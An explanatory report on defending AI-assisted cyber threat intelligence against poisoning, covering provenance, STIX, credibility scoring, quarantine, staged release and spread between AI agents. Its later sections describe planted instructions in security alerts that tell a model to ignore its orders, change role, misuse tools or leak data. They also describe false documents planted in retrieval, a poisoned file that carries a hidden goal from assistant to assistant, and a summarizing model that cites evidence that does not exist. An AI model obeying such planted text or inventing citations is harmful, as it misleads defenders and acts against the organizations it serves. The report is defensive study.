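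The result is different for two companies whose networks are separate. If both use the first product, there is a 10% chance that attackers can break into both in the same year. If one switches to the weaker product, that chance falls to 2%, but the chance that attackers can break into at least one company rises to 28%. The switch is worthwhile for two hospitals that can take over each other's patients, but not for two shops that gain nothing from each other's survival.

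A group of organizations can therefore have varied defenses even if each member uses only one product. This avoids most of the drawbacks Schneier described, because each organization's staff still have only one system to learn. But at least one member has to accept a product that is not the best available. In the phishing example, the two companies would notice the most campaigns, 92%, if one bought the common tool and the other kept its own detector. The company with the weaker detector would then be harmed whenever a warning came too late.

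## Provenance: knowing where a claim came from

A company that wants varied defenses, or wants to count four copies of a feed as one source, has to know where its data and models come from. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and through whose hands it passed. Such a record can bear on four questions about a claim, for instance that a certain domain spreads malware:

1. Who sent it?
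2. Has anyone altered it on the way?
3. What is it based on?
4. Is it true?

Recipients can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, especially when software does the checking. They may confirm that an entry came from a well-known vendor and then treat the entry as correct.

### What a signature settles

A digital signature can show who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender's software computes a hash of the message and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The recipient must also know whose key it is, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign in the owner's name.

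Even when the keys are safe, a signature says nothing about what a claim is based on or whether it is true. Three cases show the difference:

| Case | Sender | Altered? | Basis | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor signs a false indicator | Known | No | Unknown | No |
| A stranger sends a correct warning without a signature | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Five feeds sign entries that all repeat one report | All five known | No | One report | Depends on the report |

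The false detections that Microsoft sent to its customers in 2013 were an example of the first case. Attackers had misled the company before it wrote them. A signature on the detections would still have been valid, because they came from Microsoft and nobody had tampered with them on the way.

In the second case, a recipient that rejects everything unsigned throws away a correct warning. The stranger may be a researcher who found the attacker's server by chance, or an employee of a victim that does not want publicity. The recipient can still search its own logs, without knowing who gave the warning, for computers that contacted the server and then sent out large amounts of data.

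The five feeds are the most misleading case because every signature is valid and every feed may be reputable. The signatures prove that five organizations published the claim, but the claim rests on only one report. Without that information, a recipient will count one source as five, with the effects on false blocks calculated earlier.

Signatures can help show what a claim is based on if everyone who handles it adds a signed record of what they did, including a hash of the previous record. Nobody can then delete or reorder the records without breaking the chain of hashes. But checking the chain can't reveal steps that people left out, so a company can copy an entry from a competitor and start a new chain that presents the entry as its own discovery.

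Knowing the whole history of a claim would not settle whether it is true. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that established intelligence providers often blame different attackers for the same activity. Some give more weight to the servers the attackers used, and others to the ancestry of the malware. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) describes a similar limit in PROV-O, a general vocabulary for recording which people and processes produced a piece of information. PROV-O can describe where a claim about an attacker's methods came from, but it does not define how much evidence is enough to accept the claim.

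### What the exchange formats can record

STIX, the common language for threat data, has room for much of this information. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a draft with corrections to the current version, defines the following fields and links for an indicator:

| Item | What it records |
|---|---|
| Creator | The organization, person or tool that first made the entry |
| Confidence | How sure the creator is that the entry is correct, from 0 to 100 |
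| External references | Reports and other material outside STIX |
| Markings | Limits on who may see, use or reshare the entry |
| Revoked | Whether the creator has withdrawn the entry |
| Derived-from link | The earlier entry on which this one is based |

All of these are optional. Recipients can also report sightings, which are records that someone has observed an indicator. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) uses sightings and standard labels to score indicators on the sharing platform MISP. A sighting is new evidence only if the feed's own listing did not cause it, as the earlier example of feedback showed.

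The confidence field holds the creator's own opinion, so an attacker can enter 100. An expert interviewed for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) thought STIX and TAXII offered slightly too little detail on where information comes from and how people assess it.

### How often anyone fills the fields in

In practice, these fields are empty in most entries. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million different STIX objects from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. Over 90% were indicators. Among the 2.3 million indicators in STIX 2, only 10.2% identified their creator and 4.2% carried markings. The study lists the 18 fields that producers used, and confidence and external references are not among them. There were 1,273 sightings, about one for every 1,800 STIX 2 indicators.

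Indicators in the older version, STIX 1, were better documented in some ways. About 51% named a producer and 34% gave a confidence level, but only 116 of 3.8 million recorded a sighting.

These figures come from free public sources and end in April 2023. Private groups may keep better records. A missing name matters little to someone who downloads an entry directly from the company that made it, because they know whose server it came from. But when they pass the entry on, the next organization has no way to recover the name.

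The rules for republishing can hide an entry's origin even when the first sender filled everything in. According to OASIS, a company that passes on an entry unchanged must keep the creator's name, but one that changes anything, even the description, must make a new entry with a new identifier and becomes its creator. The standard recommends adding a derived-from link to the original but does not require it. Five companies that each reword the same report can therefore follow the rules and still appear as five separate creators. If three companies in a row each reword an entry and add the link 80% of the time, only about half of the entries will arrive with a complete trail.

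A missing derived-from link also makes an error harder to withdraw, because only an entry's creator may revoke it. Suppose vendor A lists a harmless domain as malicious, vendor B republishes the entry with a better description, and A then discovers the mistake and revokes its own entry. B's entry remains valid. B's customers depend on B noticing A's correction, unless B's entry links to A's, in which case they could have their software flag every entry based on a revoked one.

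Information can also disappear between a web page and the data that machines read. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, lets people who disclose a security flaw credit whoever reported it. *Never Emitted* (2026) found that, as of August 26, 2026, these credits were still missing from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records, although every record included other optional details such as severity. The cause may be harmless, since the export software may never have covered a field that people often leave blank. Whatever the cause, an AI defender that reads only the exported records can't see who was credited with reporting a flaw.

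### Confirmation from the place where the data began

A recent experiment shows why software that counts confirmations needs to track where its data came from. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs malware in a sandbox, converts the results to STIX and determines which items are reliable enough for automatic blocking. An item qualifies if at least one source other than the sandbox also lists it. In the experiment, 35 malware samples produced 489 items, of which 48 qualified.

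Of those 48, however, 34 were hashes of the malware files themselves, which the researchers had downloaded from MalwareBazaar, the same public collection that confirmed the hashes. Kekatos and colleagues point this out and count only the other 14 as independent. Those 14 were addresses and domains listed on ThreatFox, a feed that the system queries with the same access key because abuse.ch provides both it and MalwareBazaar. A contributor who uploads a sample to one may well report its servers to the other, so even the 14 may be less independent than they seem.

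The system could have excluded the 34 hashes automatically if each sample had carried a record of its origin and the rule had ignored confirmations from that origin. This would not protect against a false entry planted on ThreatFox, which the researchers acknowledge could make a harmless item eligible for blocking.

The same system also uses a language model to summarize the findings for an analyst, and requires it to cite the items that support each statement. The model wrote 437 statements about the 35 samples. Only 28% cited existing items, while 60% cited nothing and 12% cited items that did not exist. The software deleted the last group and marked the uncited statements as unsupported. For the 11 samples that yielded the most data, 79% of statements cited existing items.

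Like a signature, this check is limited. The software confirms that the cited item exists, but not that it supports the statement. The researchers briefly examined the statements with valid citations and found no unsupported claims, though they do not present this as a full study.

### Signatures and ingredient lists for models

A developer can sign an AI model in much the same way as a message. The developer hashes each of the model's files, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. A security company that downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. This would expose later changes like those in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

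An ingredient record, often called an AI bill of materials, lists a model's base model and version, its datasets, any other models that generated training examples, and the software involved. If someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, companies can look up which of their products used it. Customers could also see whether two competing security products share a base model, or whether both vendors bought training examples from the same supplier.

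The record is only as detailed as the developer makes it. An entry such as "public web pages, collected in March" would be accurate but would not help anyone find 250 poisoned documents among billions. Even with a complete list of pages, no one could tell which were harmful without knowing what to look for. The developer may also lack some of the information, for example if a supplier does not disclose which model wrote its examples.

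Companies can also compare a model with known malicious ones. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the hashes of four malicious files that investigators found in two collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An attacker can avoid an exact match by changing one byte of a file, so the paper also discusses similarity hashes, which are similar for nearly identical files. These could reveal that a new model is a modified copy of a known malicious one, but researchers still have to work out which features of a model to compare.

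### Scoring a document by its support

Threat reports in ordinary prose seldom have STIX fields or signatures. For AI systems that read such reports, Jia and colleagues designed AuthRank, a credibility score meant to reconstruct part of the reports' provenance from the documents themselves. It adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them.

The first step is to build a graph that shows which documents support which. Threat reports rarely contain citations, and an author may cite a report in order to refute it, so the researchers had a language model infer the links. It compared pairs of documents and rated from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continued the older one. If the rating was high enough, they treated the pair as a citation from the newer document to the older one, weighted by the rating. To save computing time, they compared only pairs with fairly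 similar texts. They also tried linking individual claims instead of whole documents. This separated true from false claims well, but the results were hard to convert back into document scores.

The next step computes an authority score for each document *i*:

*α(i) = (1 − β) / n + β × the sum over all documents j that cite i of [w(j,i) / W(j)] × α(j)*

The symbols mean the following:

- *α(i)* and *α(j)* are the authority scores of the two documents.
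- *n* is the number of documents in the collection.
- *β* sets how much citations matter. The researchers used 0.85, so 15% of the weight goes equally to all documents.
- *w(j,i)* is the weight of the citation from *j* to *i*.
- *W(j)* is the total weight of all the citations that *j* makes, so a document that cites many others adds little to each.

In a collection of four documents, reports B and C each cite only report A, and nobody cites the false report D. B, C and D each score 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. A scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.101, which is 2.7 times as much. The method scores A above the false report, as intended, but the genuine reports B and C score no higher than D because nobody has cited them yet.

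Two adjustments are meant to help newer documents. Time decay lowers the scores of old ones. A document keeps its full score until it reaches a chosen age *r*, and after that the system multiplies its score by

*1 − λ × (t − r)*

where *t* is the document's age in months and *λ* is the rate of decay, which the researchers set to 0.01. The result cannot fall below zero. If *r* is 12 months, a three-year-old report keeps 76% of its score. The other adjustment is author credibility, the average decayed score of the author's earlier documents. For a document with several authors, the system averages their credibility.

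The system adds author credibility to the document's decayed score, then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A final score of 0.9 therefore means that a document has a lot of support compared with the rest of the collection, not that it has a 90% chance of being true.

The system applies the score after an ordinary search. If the language model is to read five documents, the system finds the ten that best match the question and keeps the five with the highest AuthRank. Searching first prevents a famous but irrelevant report from displacing a relevant one. The language model also receives the scores, with instructions to prefer more authoritative documents. An AI agent that searches repeatedly can use the scores at each step.

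### How well the scores worked

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on a standard set of general questions, with one to five false documents planted for each question. AuthRank improved answer accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. These documents had no dates or authors, so the test did not cover either adjustment.

They then asked five questions about well-known attacker groups, using the same collection of excerpts from the earlier example of an attacker's new domain. For each question, they added ten false passages.

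| Question | Correct answer | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Cozy Bear affiliated with? | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organization is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
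| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Testing companies' security | None found | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

For the question about Scattered Spider's purpose, the search returned only false passages, so it had no genuine passage to move up the list. The model declined to answer because none of the passages had much authority. Declining was better than repeating the false claim, but an attacker who only wanted to keep defenders from learning the answer would have succeeded.

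Five questions are too few to measure a success rate, as the researchers say. The questions were also easy in that a language model has probably read a lot about Cozy Bear and Lazarus Group during training. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* rejected false claims about famous subjects without credibility scores. The researchers don't report the model's answers to the same questions without AuthRank, so the results don't show how much of the success was due to the scores.

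The method is weakest on new threats. In the example of the attacker's new domain, the model disregarded the false blog post, which had a score of only 0.05. If an unknown researcher had published a true warning about that domain, the post would have had no citations either, and the model might well have dismissed it too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a real drawback, since the first report of a threat is often the most valuable. They did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports.

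They also assume an attacker who tries to get false documents into the search results but does not know about the scores. An attacker who did know could publish follow-up posts. In the four-document example, two more false reports citing D would give it exactly the same score as A. The attacker could also impersonate a respected author or mix true statements with the false one. The researchers noticed that their language model sometimes linked genuine documents to false ones because the false ones contained correct facts. They propose starting from a small set of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree, but they have tested neither remedy.

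Honest repetition could cause trouble even without such an attacker. If five news sites repeat a mistaken report, their articles will look like continuations of it, and the original will probably gain authority. AuthRank measures how much support a document has but cannot detect whether the supporting sources checked the claim themselves.

### Tracing sources and protecting them

More complete records would help recipients, but people who supply threat data often have good reasons to stay anonymous. A company that reports a ransomware attack may lose customers, see its share price fall or reveal to competitors what software it uses. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022) describe the relationship between privacy, trust and accountability as paradoxical. Contributors want anonymity, recipients want proof that the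 data comes from a reputable source, and the sharing group needs to hold people responsible for false reports.

A pseudonym is a partial solution. OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) advises contributors who want anonymity to use an anonymous identity instead of leaving the creator field empty. A sharing group can keep a private list of who is behind each identity. Recipients can then see that a warning came from the same contributor whose last ten warnings were right, and the group can expel a contributor who lies. But the list becomes a valuable target, and small details in a report can reveal who a contributor is. If only one hospital in a region uses a certain medical system, a report of an attack on that system identifies the hospital even under a pseudonym.

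Another approach makes contributors pay a deposit, which they lose if their report turns out to be false. This creates some accountability without revealing anyone's name. But someone has to decide what is false, and Dunnett and colleagues call that an open problem. A contributor could lose money over a correct warning that nobody else can confirm yet. If reviewers receive a share of lost deposits, they have a reason to reject honest reports.

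Governments have also complicated sharing by restricting security companies from rival countries. In January 2026, China reportedly told its companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen US and Israeli firms, and the United States had earlier banned Kaspersky. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that provenance could keep threat intelligence moving across such borders if recipients asked how it was produced rather than who produced it. A provenance record would show when the threat was first observed, what kind of analysis was done and which independent parties confirmed it, while leaving out sensitive details. A company barred from using a foreign vendor's software could still accept the vendor's finding if an approved domestic company had repeated the analysis.

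The proposal includes signed records, linked into chains and anchored in a ledger that no single country controls. The records would be hard to alter later, but a vendor could still sign a false account of how it analyzed a file. A recipient has to trust someone to describe the method honestly, so it still matters who produced the data. Who would run the system is also unresolved. The Internet Governance Project says it would need institutions that companies under rival governments all accept as legitimate, and calls the design of those institutions an unsolved problem.

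Having a domestic company repeat the analysis avoids much of the difficulty, because the recipient already trusts that company. But the company needs the original file or other evidence. Many recipients probably get only the domain, as the tracing experiment by Galloway and colleagues suggested, so they would have a signed history of the accusation but no evidence to test it against.

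## Quarantine: holding new intelligence before acting on it

An organization that cannot verify a report that something is malicious can still decide how quickly and how strongly to act on it. Quarantine means keeping new data separate, or limiting what systems may do with it, until someone has checked it. A hospital might put a newly listed domain on a watch list for six hours before its firewall blocks it.

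A filter rejects an entry when it arrives, so the organization loses a genuine warning if the filter is wrong. Rollback undoes an entry after it has taken effect, when it may already have done some harm. Quarantine postpones the decision whether to act on an entry. This is useful only if something could expose a false entry in the meantime, such as a correction from the source or a search of the organization's own logs, because otherwise the delay only gives attackers more time.

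### Seven designs and what they catch

| Design | How it works | Poisoning it can catch | Poisoning it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of items never to block automatically | An entry that accuses a listed item goes to an analyst | False accusations against services the organization knows it uses | False reassurance, and accusations against unlisted services |
| Format and size checks | Software holds or trims entries that are malformed or too long | Padded text and some planted instructions | Well-formed lies |
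| Observe-only mode | The defender records what it would have blocked | False accusations against anything in regular use | Most false reassurance |
| Staged release | A few organizations receive the entry first | False accusations that cause visible trouble | False reassurance, and accusations against services the first recipients don't use |
| Limits on automatic action | The defender may take only certain actions, or only so many per hour | Mass false blocks, and instructions to do something forbidden | One false block of an important service |
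| Expiry dates | An entry lapses unless new evidence renews it | False entries that nobody noticed, but only after a time | Attacks that finish before the entry expires |
| Return to the last good version | The operator restores an earlier copy | Any poisoning that someone has noticed | Poisoning already present in the earlier copy |

The first design is part of a method that researchers call "low-regret", where regret is the harm an organization does to itself by blocking something it needs. CISA advises organizations to list the addresses, domains and files that their operations use. If an entry lists one of these as malicious and nobody can dismiss it as a false positive, it counts as high-regret and goes to an analyst. This is better than discarding the entry, because attackers sometimes take over services that an organization relies on.

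Observe-only mode can take a long time to reveal a mistake. If a company contacts its payroll server once a month, a day of observation has only about a 3% chance of including that contact. Searching the past 90 days of logs would take minutes and find about three contacts. If the logs show that nobody in the organization has used a flagged domain, blocking it will probably disrupt nothing, so there is little reason to wait.

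However, this test measures only the effect on the organization that does the blocking. The thousand companies in the earlier example would find no traffic to the small shop's new domain in their logs, so each could block it with little regret and none would discover the mistake.

Limits on automatic action can depend on the type of indicator. *Indicators of Compromise* (RFC Editor, 2023) explains that a hash identifies one exact file, whereas blocks on IP addresses and domains have varying false positive rates. An organization might therefore block hashes automatically but hold addresses for review. It would still need a never-block list, because a hash can belong to a widely used program. If the organization caps the number of blocks per hour, an attacker can use up the allowance with false entries and leave genuine ones waiting.

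Expiry dates sacrifice little protection when attackers change their infrastructure often. CISA notes that attackers quickly stop using specific indicators, so many old blocks no longer protect anyone, but they can still harm whoever takes over a blocked address. An entry can outlast its original expiry date if the system counts each blocked connection as a new sighting and renews the entry.

Restoring an earlier version also removes the genuine warnings added since, and it fails if the poisoning is older than the saved copy. Kaspersky Lab's false verdicts of 2012, for instance, were in its database for months before they caused visible harm.

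### A pipeline with several checks

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a security operations center where a language model analyzes alerts. The design combines format checks with limits on automatic action. It treats both the organization's logs and outside threat feeds as untrusted, because an attacker could hide instructions in either. An instruction hidden in an indicator's description could remain unnoticed in a feed until an ordinary alert caused the system to look up that indicator.

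The system works as follows:

1. Before it combines events into alerts, software searches each record for excessive length, suspicious encoding and known forms of planted instruction. It shortens long text and replaces the instructions with harmless markers, but keeps the rest of the record for investigators.
2. The language model checks the resulting alert for instructions aimed at an AI system. If it finds any, the alert does not go on to the main analysis.
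3. The model analyzes the alert and proposes an action.
4. The model checks its own answer, which must be in the right format and choose one of four actions: block an IP address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing.
5. If either of the model's checks stops something, the system sends a high-priority alert to the analysts' dashboard.

In the first test, the researchers put an instruction and a lot of padding in the username of a failed login, and the first step neutralized it. They then planted instructions in 20 alerts. Each told the model to ignore its orders, play another role, misuse its tools, or leak data. The pattern search caught three of the 20, and the checks by the model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, caught 18. Of the two the model missed, one tried to misuse a tool and the other took control of the model.

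With only 20 cases, the true detection rate of the model's checks could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The results also don't show how often the checks would stop harmless alerts. The same model did the analysis and both checks, so text that misleads it once may well mislead it again.

Although Gazani and colleagues describe poisoned feeds as a threat, they tested only alerts from logs. Their design also looks for instructions rather than false claims. A feed entry that falsely lists a laboratory's server as malicious need not contain any instruction, but it may still lead the model to propose blocking the server. The final check would accept this proposal because blocking an IP address is one of the four permitted actions. A never-block list that included the server would catch the mistake.

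### Releasing an entry in stages

Suppose 1,000 organizations receive a bad entry in stages of 10, 90 and 900. Each of the first two stages has an 80% chance of exposing the entry in time to stop the next one. The first ten organizations always receive it. The next 90 receive it only if the first stage fails to expose it, which happens 20% of the time, and the last 900 only if both stages fail, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. The expected number of organizations affected is

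*10 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.04 × 900 = 10 + 18 + 36 = 64*

With staged release, a poisoned entry reaches an average of 64 organizations, compared with 1,000 without stages. It reaches ten organizations 80% of the time, 100 organizations 16% of the time, and all 1,000 the remaining 4% of the time. An attacker who plants 25 such entries can expect one to reach all 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the two stages fail independently. If the same blind spot causes both to fail, the entry reaches everyone 20% of the time and the expected number rises to 208.

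The choice of early recipients matters too. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 organizations use the accused server, and any of them would raise the alarm in time. If the operator picks the early recipients at random, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is among the first ten, and a 12% chance that none is among the first 100. On average, the entry reaches about 190 organizations. The operator can lower that average by including different kinds of organization in the first stage, such as a hospital, a bank and a school.

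### What waiting costs

When the warning is genuine, the last 900 organizations go unprotected the longest. If each of the first two stages lasts six hours, the second group waits six hours and the last group waits 12.

Suppose an attacker will hit ten of the 1,000 organizations, at random times after the warning comes out, and the warning stops the attack wherever it has already arrived. The table shows how many organizations suffer an attack that immediate release would have prevented:

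| Length of each early stage | Attacks spread over 48 hours | Attacks spread over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Staged release spares an average of 936 organizations from each bad entry. If one entry in 1,000 is bad, staging spares about 0.9 organizations per entry, averaged over all entries. Assuming a false block does as much harm as a successful attack, staging at that rate is worthwhile only for one-hour stages with slow attacks. If one entry in 100 is bad, the average rises to about 9.4 organizations and, under the same assumption, staging is worthwhile in every case except six-hour stages with fast attacks.

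These figures overstate how well short stages work because they assume that an hour is enough for an 80% chance of exposing a bad entry. In practice, a shorter stage gives people less time to notice a problem.

Recent evidence suggests that many attacks are fast. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that, for software flaws with published working attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed from January through June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China attacked one critical flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure.

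Some of this early activity is probably harmless. In the first 24 hours after a Linux flaw was disclosed in April 2026, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw were related to testing based on the public code. But CrowdStrike also found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure, so a defender could not safely have ignored the first day's events.

Security products already let customers choose how long to hold an update before installing it. Palo Alto Networks' *Best Practices for Applications and Threats Content Updates* distinguishes security-first networks from "mission-critical" ones, where availability matters more than having the latest threat signatures. Indeni's *Content update schedule is not following best practices* gives the recommended holding time as less than six hours for security-first networks and 24 to 48 hours for mission-critical ones. Palo Alto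 Networks' *Best Practices for Content Updates* advises security-first organizations against a separate hold for updates that identify new applications, because that hold also delays protection against new threats.

A customer that waits 48 hours would get its update after most of the exploitation in CrowdStrike's data had already happened. Waiting also works only if other customers install the update first. If everyone waited, nobody would discover the update's faults during that time.

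Organizations can avoid much of this delay by holding only the entries that could hurt them. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, helped run a pilot for US state and local governments with a feed of low-regret indicators, which an agency could block automatically with near certainty that this would not disrupt its operations. Participating states cut the time needed to block malicious domains from three days to three minutes, according to WorkScoop. APL reported that automation cut the response time in another exercise from 11 hours to 10 minutes. These results show that automatic blocking is fast, but they don't show how well the sorting would withstand an attacker who made a false entry look low-regret. The method is also several years old, and CISA has archived its *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*.

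The length of a quarantine hardly matters for the fastest attacks. CrowdStrike describes a case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. At that speed, a warning from another organization would rarely arrive in time, even without a quarantine. The victim's own AI defender would have to act on what it could detect, such as a strange login followed by a large download, and a quarantine on shared intelligence need not slow that down.

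### Release practices after two large outages

Before its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes, however, reached most of the network within seconds. According to Cloudflare, this speed was often useful but rarely necessary.

A second configuration change caused another outage on December 5, 2025. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it. Both changes were meant to keep up with attackers. The first updated the model that detects bots, and the second was part of an attempt to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

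On May 1, 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong. If a program can't read a new file, it uses the last good one. If that is also unavailable, each product either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or stops it, depending on which is less harmful.

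For the bot detector, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through. This keeps websites running after an accident, but an attacker who corrupted both files could switch off the detector. Falling back to the old file helps only when the new one is unreadable. The system would stop a readable file with false contents only after the file changed the health measurements.

One of the reforms itself caused an outage. According to Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026), engineers had automated the removal of internet address ranges that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. A faulty query returned every customer-owned range instead of only those marked for removal, and the program began deleting them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that Cloudflare was automating this task to make it safer.

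The program removed the ranges one at a time and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306, roughly a quarter, when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. It worked slowly enough that the engineer could stop it before it reached the other customers, but no automatic check intervened. Cloudflare then took more than four hours to finish restoring the ranges, partly because its new rollback system was not yet in use. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too quickly or too broadly.

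It is too early to know whether the finished reforms work. Smaller incidents have continued. IsDown's *POST requests not succeeding* (2026) records a minor problem that lasted about two hours in July, and APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records a delay in applying some firewall changes on November 25. Cloudflare's list of incident reports showed no new global outage between May and mid-August 2026, but it also omitted the February outage, so it may omit others. Even a complete list would be weak evidence, because a company that averages one global outage a year has about a 75% chance of going three and a half months without one.

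CrowdStrike made similar changes after its faulty update of July 2024. That month, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send updates to a small group of computers first and then release them more widely in stages. By August it had added these stages, which it calls rings, and it keeps an update in each ring while it collects data on the effects. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a particular version. The software can also detect when a computer crashes repeatedly and put it into safe mode.

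The first ring would almost certainly have caught the 2024 update, because computers crashed soon after receiving it. But CrowdStrike's account includes no example of the rings stopping a faulty update, so there is no public evidence of how well they work against less obvious faults.

### When a bad entry causes no visible fault

CrowdStrike says its staged release should limit crashes, sudden increases in false positives and poor performance. An entry that makes defenders ignore an attack may cause none of these. It may even look like an improvement, because analysts receive fewer alerts.

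Suppose an attacker gets a false entry into a feed saying that a certain domain is harmless, then waits to use the domain until all 1,000 organizations have the entry. During the early stages there is no attack to miss, so nothing goes wrong. If each stage has a 5% chance of exposing the entry instead of 80%, the expected number of organizations affected is

*10 + 0.95 × 90 + 0.9025 × 900 ≈ 908*

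Longer stages would help little, because the attacker can wait longer. Even accidental faults can stay hidden, as CrowdStrike's did through four earlier updates.

Defenders can quarantine reassuring entries for much longer than accusations. Delaying a genuine accusation leaves organizations open to attack, while delaying a genuine reassurance mostly means analysts spend time on some avoidable false alarms. An organization could also forbid its AI defender from closing an alert solely because a shared source lists the domain as harmless.

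Another option is to keep the previous version of the feed running in observe-only mode and compare its alerts with those from the new version. An analyst can then examine any alert that the old version would have raised but the new one suppresses. Replaying recorded attacks would also reveal an entry that hides a known type of attack. Neither method catches a false entry for a new domain that the old version would not have flagged and that appears in no recorded attack. An expiry date would limit how long the attacker could rely on such an entry, but an attacker who knew the date could strike before it.

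## When AI agents pass corrupted information to one another

Staged release works only if someone runs the feed and decides who receives an entry first. AI agents also exchange information through channels where no one does this. An agent may read a report, save part of it to memory, and weeks later include it in its own report, which other agents read. Those agents can pass it on in the same way, so an error can spread far beyond its first reader.

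| Channel | How corrupted content travels | What removing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | One agent writes a file that other agents read | Finding every file that contains it |
| Memory | An agent saves a note and uses it in later tasks | Cleaning each agent's notes |
| Messages | One agent tells another directly | Finding every agent that saved the message |
| Skills | An agent installs a package of instructions that someone else published | Removing the package from the registry and from every agent that installed it |

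A skill gives an agent instructions for a task and may include program code. People publish skills in online registries, much as they publish phone apps in app stores.

AI defenders can also write to shared channels. In Plotnikov and colleagues' system, one agent's finding can become a rule for every organization after human review. But the main experiments on how content spreads used personal assistants and coding agents rather than defenders.

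### When the spread dies out

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the corrupted content. One can estimate it as

*R = contacts × chance of passing on × chance of adoption*

Contacts are the agents that read what the affected agent writes. The chance of passing on is the chance that a contact receives a working copy of the content. The chance of adoption is the chance that the contact then saves the content and acts on it.

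Suppose five agents read each affected agent's work, 40% of them receive the corrupted content, and 70% of those adopt it. Each affected agent then affects an average of R = 5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.4 others. The first agent affects 1.4 others on average, those affect about 2 more, and those affect about 2.7 more, until few unaffected agents remain. If only 20% receive the content, R is 0.7, and the spread dies out after affecting an average of 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 agents, including the first.

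If checks stop a share *c* of transfers, R falls to R × (1 − *c*). The spread dies out if this is below 1, which requires

*c > 1 − 1/R*

With an R of 1.3, checks need to stop about 23% of transfers. With an R of 2.1, they need to stop about 52%.

A broadcast feed has no such threshold. If a feed sends a false entry to 1,000 organizations and each has a 52% chance of catching it, an average of 480 still act on it. Raising the chance to 60% reduces this to 400. Among agents with an R of 2.1, checks that stop 60% of transfers reduce R to 0.84. One affected agent then leads to about six in total, however large the network is. But a feed's operator can withdraw a false entry for everyone, while nobody can withdraw notes and files scattered among thousands of agents.

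The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If every agent instead uses the same check, which always recognizes the same 60% of possible wordings and misses the rest, an attack with a wording it misses spreads with the full R of 2.1. An attacker who tries three unrelated wordings then has a 78% chance that at least one gets past every agent's check.

### One poisoned file among personal assistants

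*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measured this kind of spread in 36 simulated workplaces and homes. Each had 3 to 12 people, and each person had an AI assistant with private files and memory. The assistants read, wrote and edited files when their users asked. They could not contact one another, but the users exchanged the files.

The researchers put one poisoned file into each simulation. It contained a planted goal, such as remembering that the user preferred a certain drink, and instructions for carrying the goal into later files. They tuned the instructions for each model on separate simulations, then left them unchanged for the test. They also ran each model in three larger simulations with 30 agents and three poisoned files.

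| Model | Assistants affected in the 36 simulations | Agents affected in the 30-agent runs | Early R | Share of transfers to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 | 23% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 38% |

The early R covers agents affected in the first 15 of up to 60 time steps. R later fell below 1 for every model, mainly because few unaffected agents were left. The number of affected agents grew steadily, by about one every two steps, because agents could adopt the content only as fast as people exchanged files.

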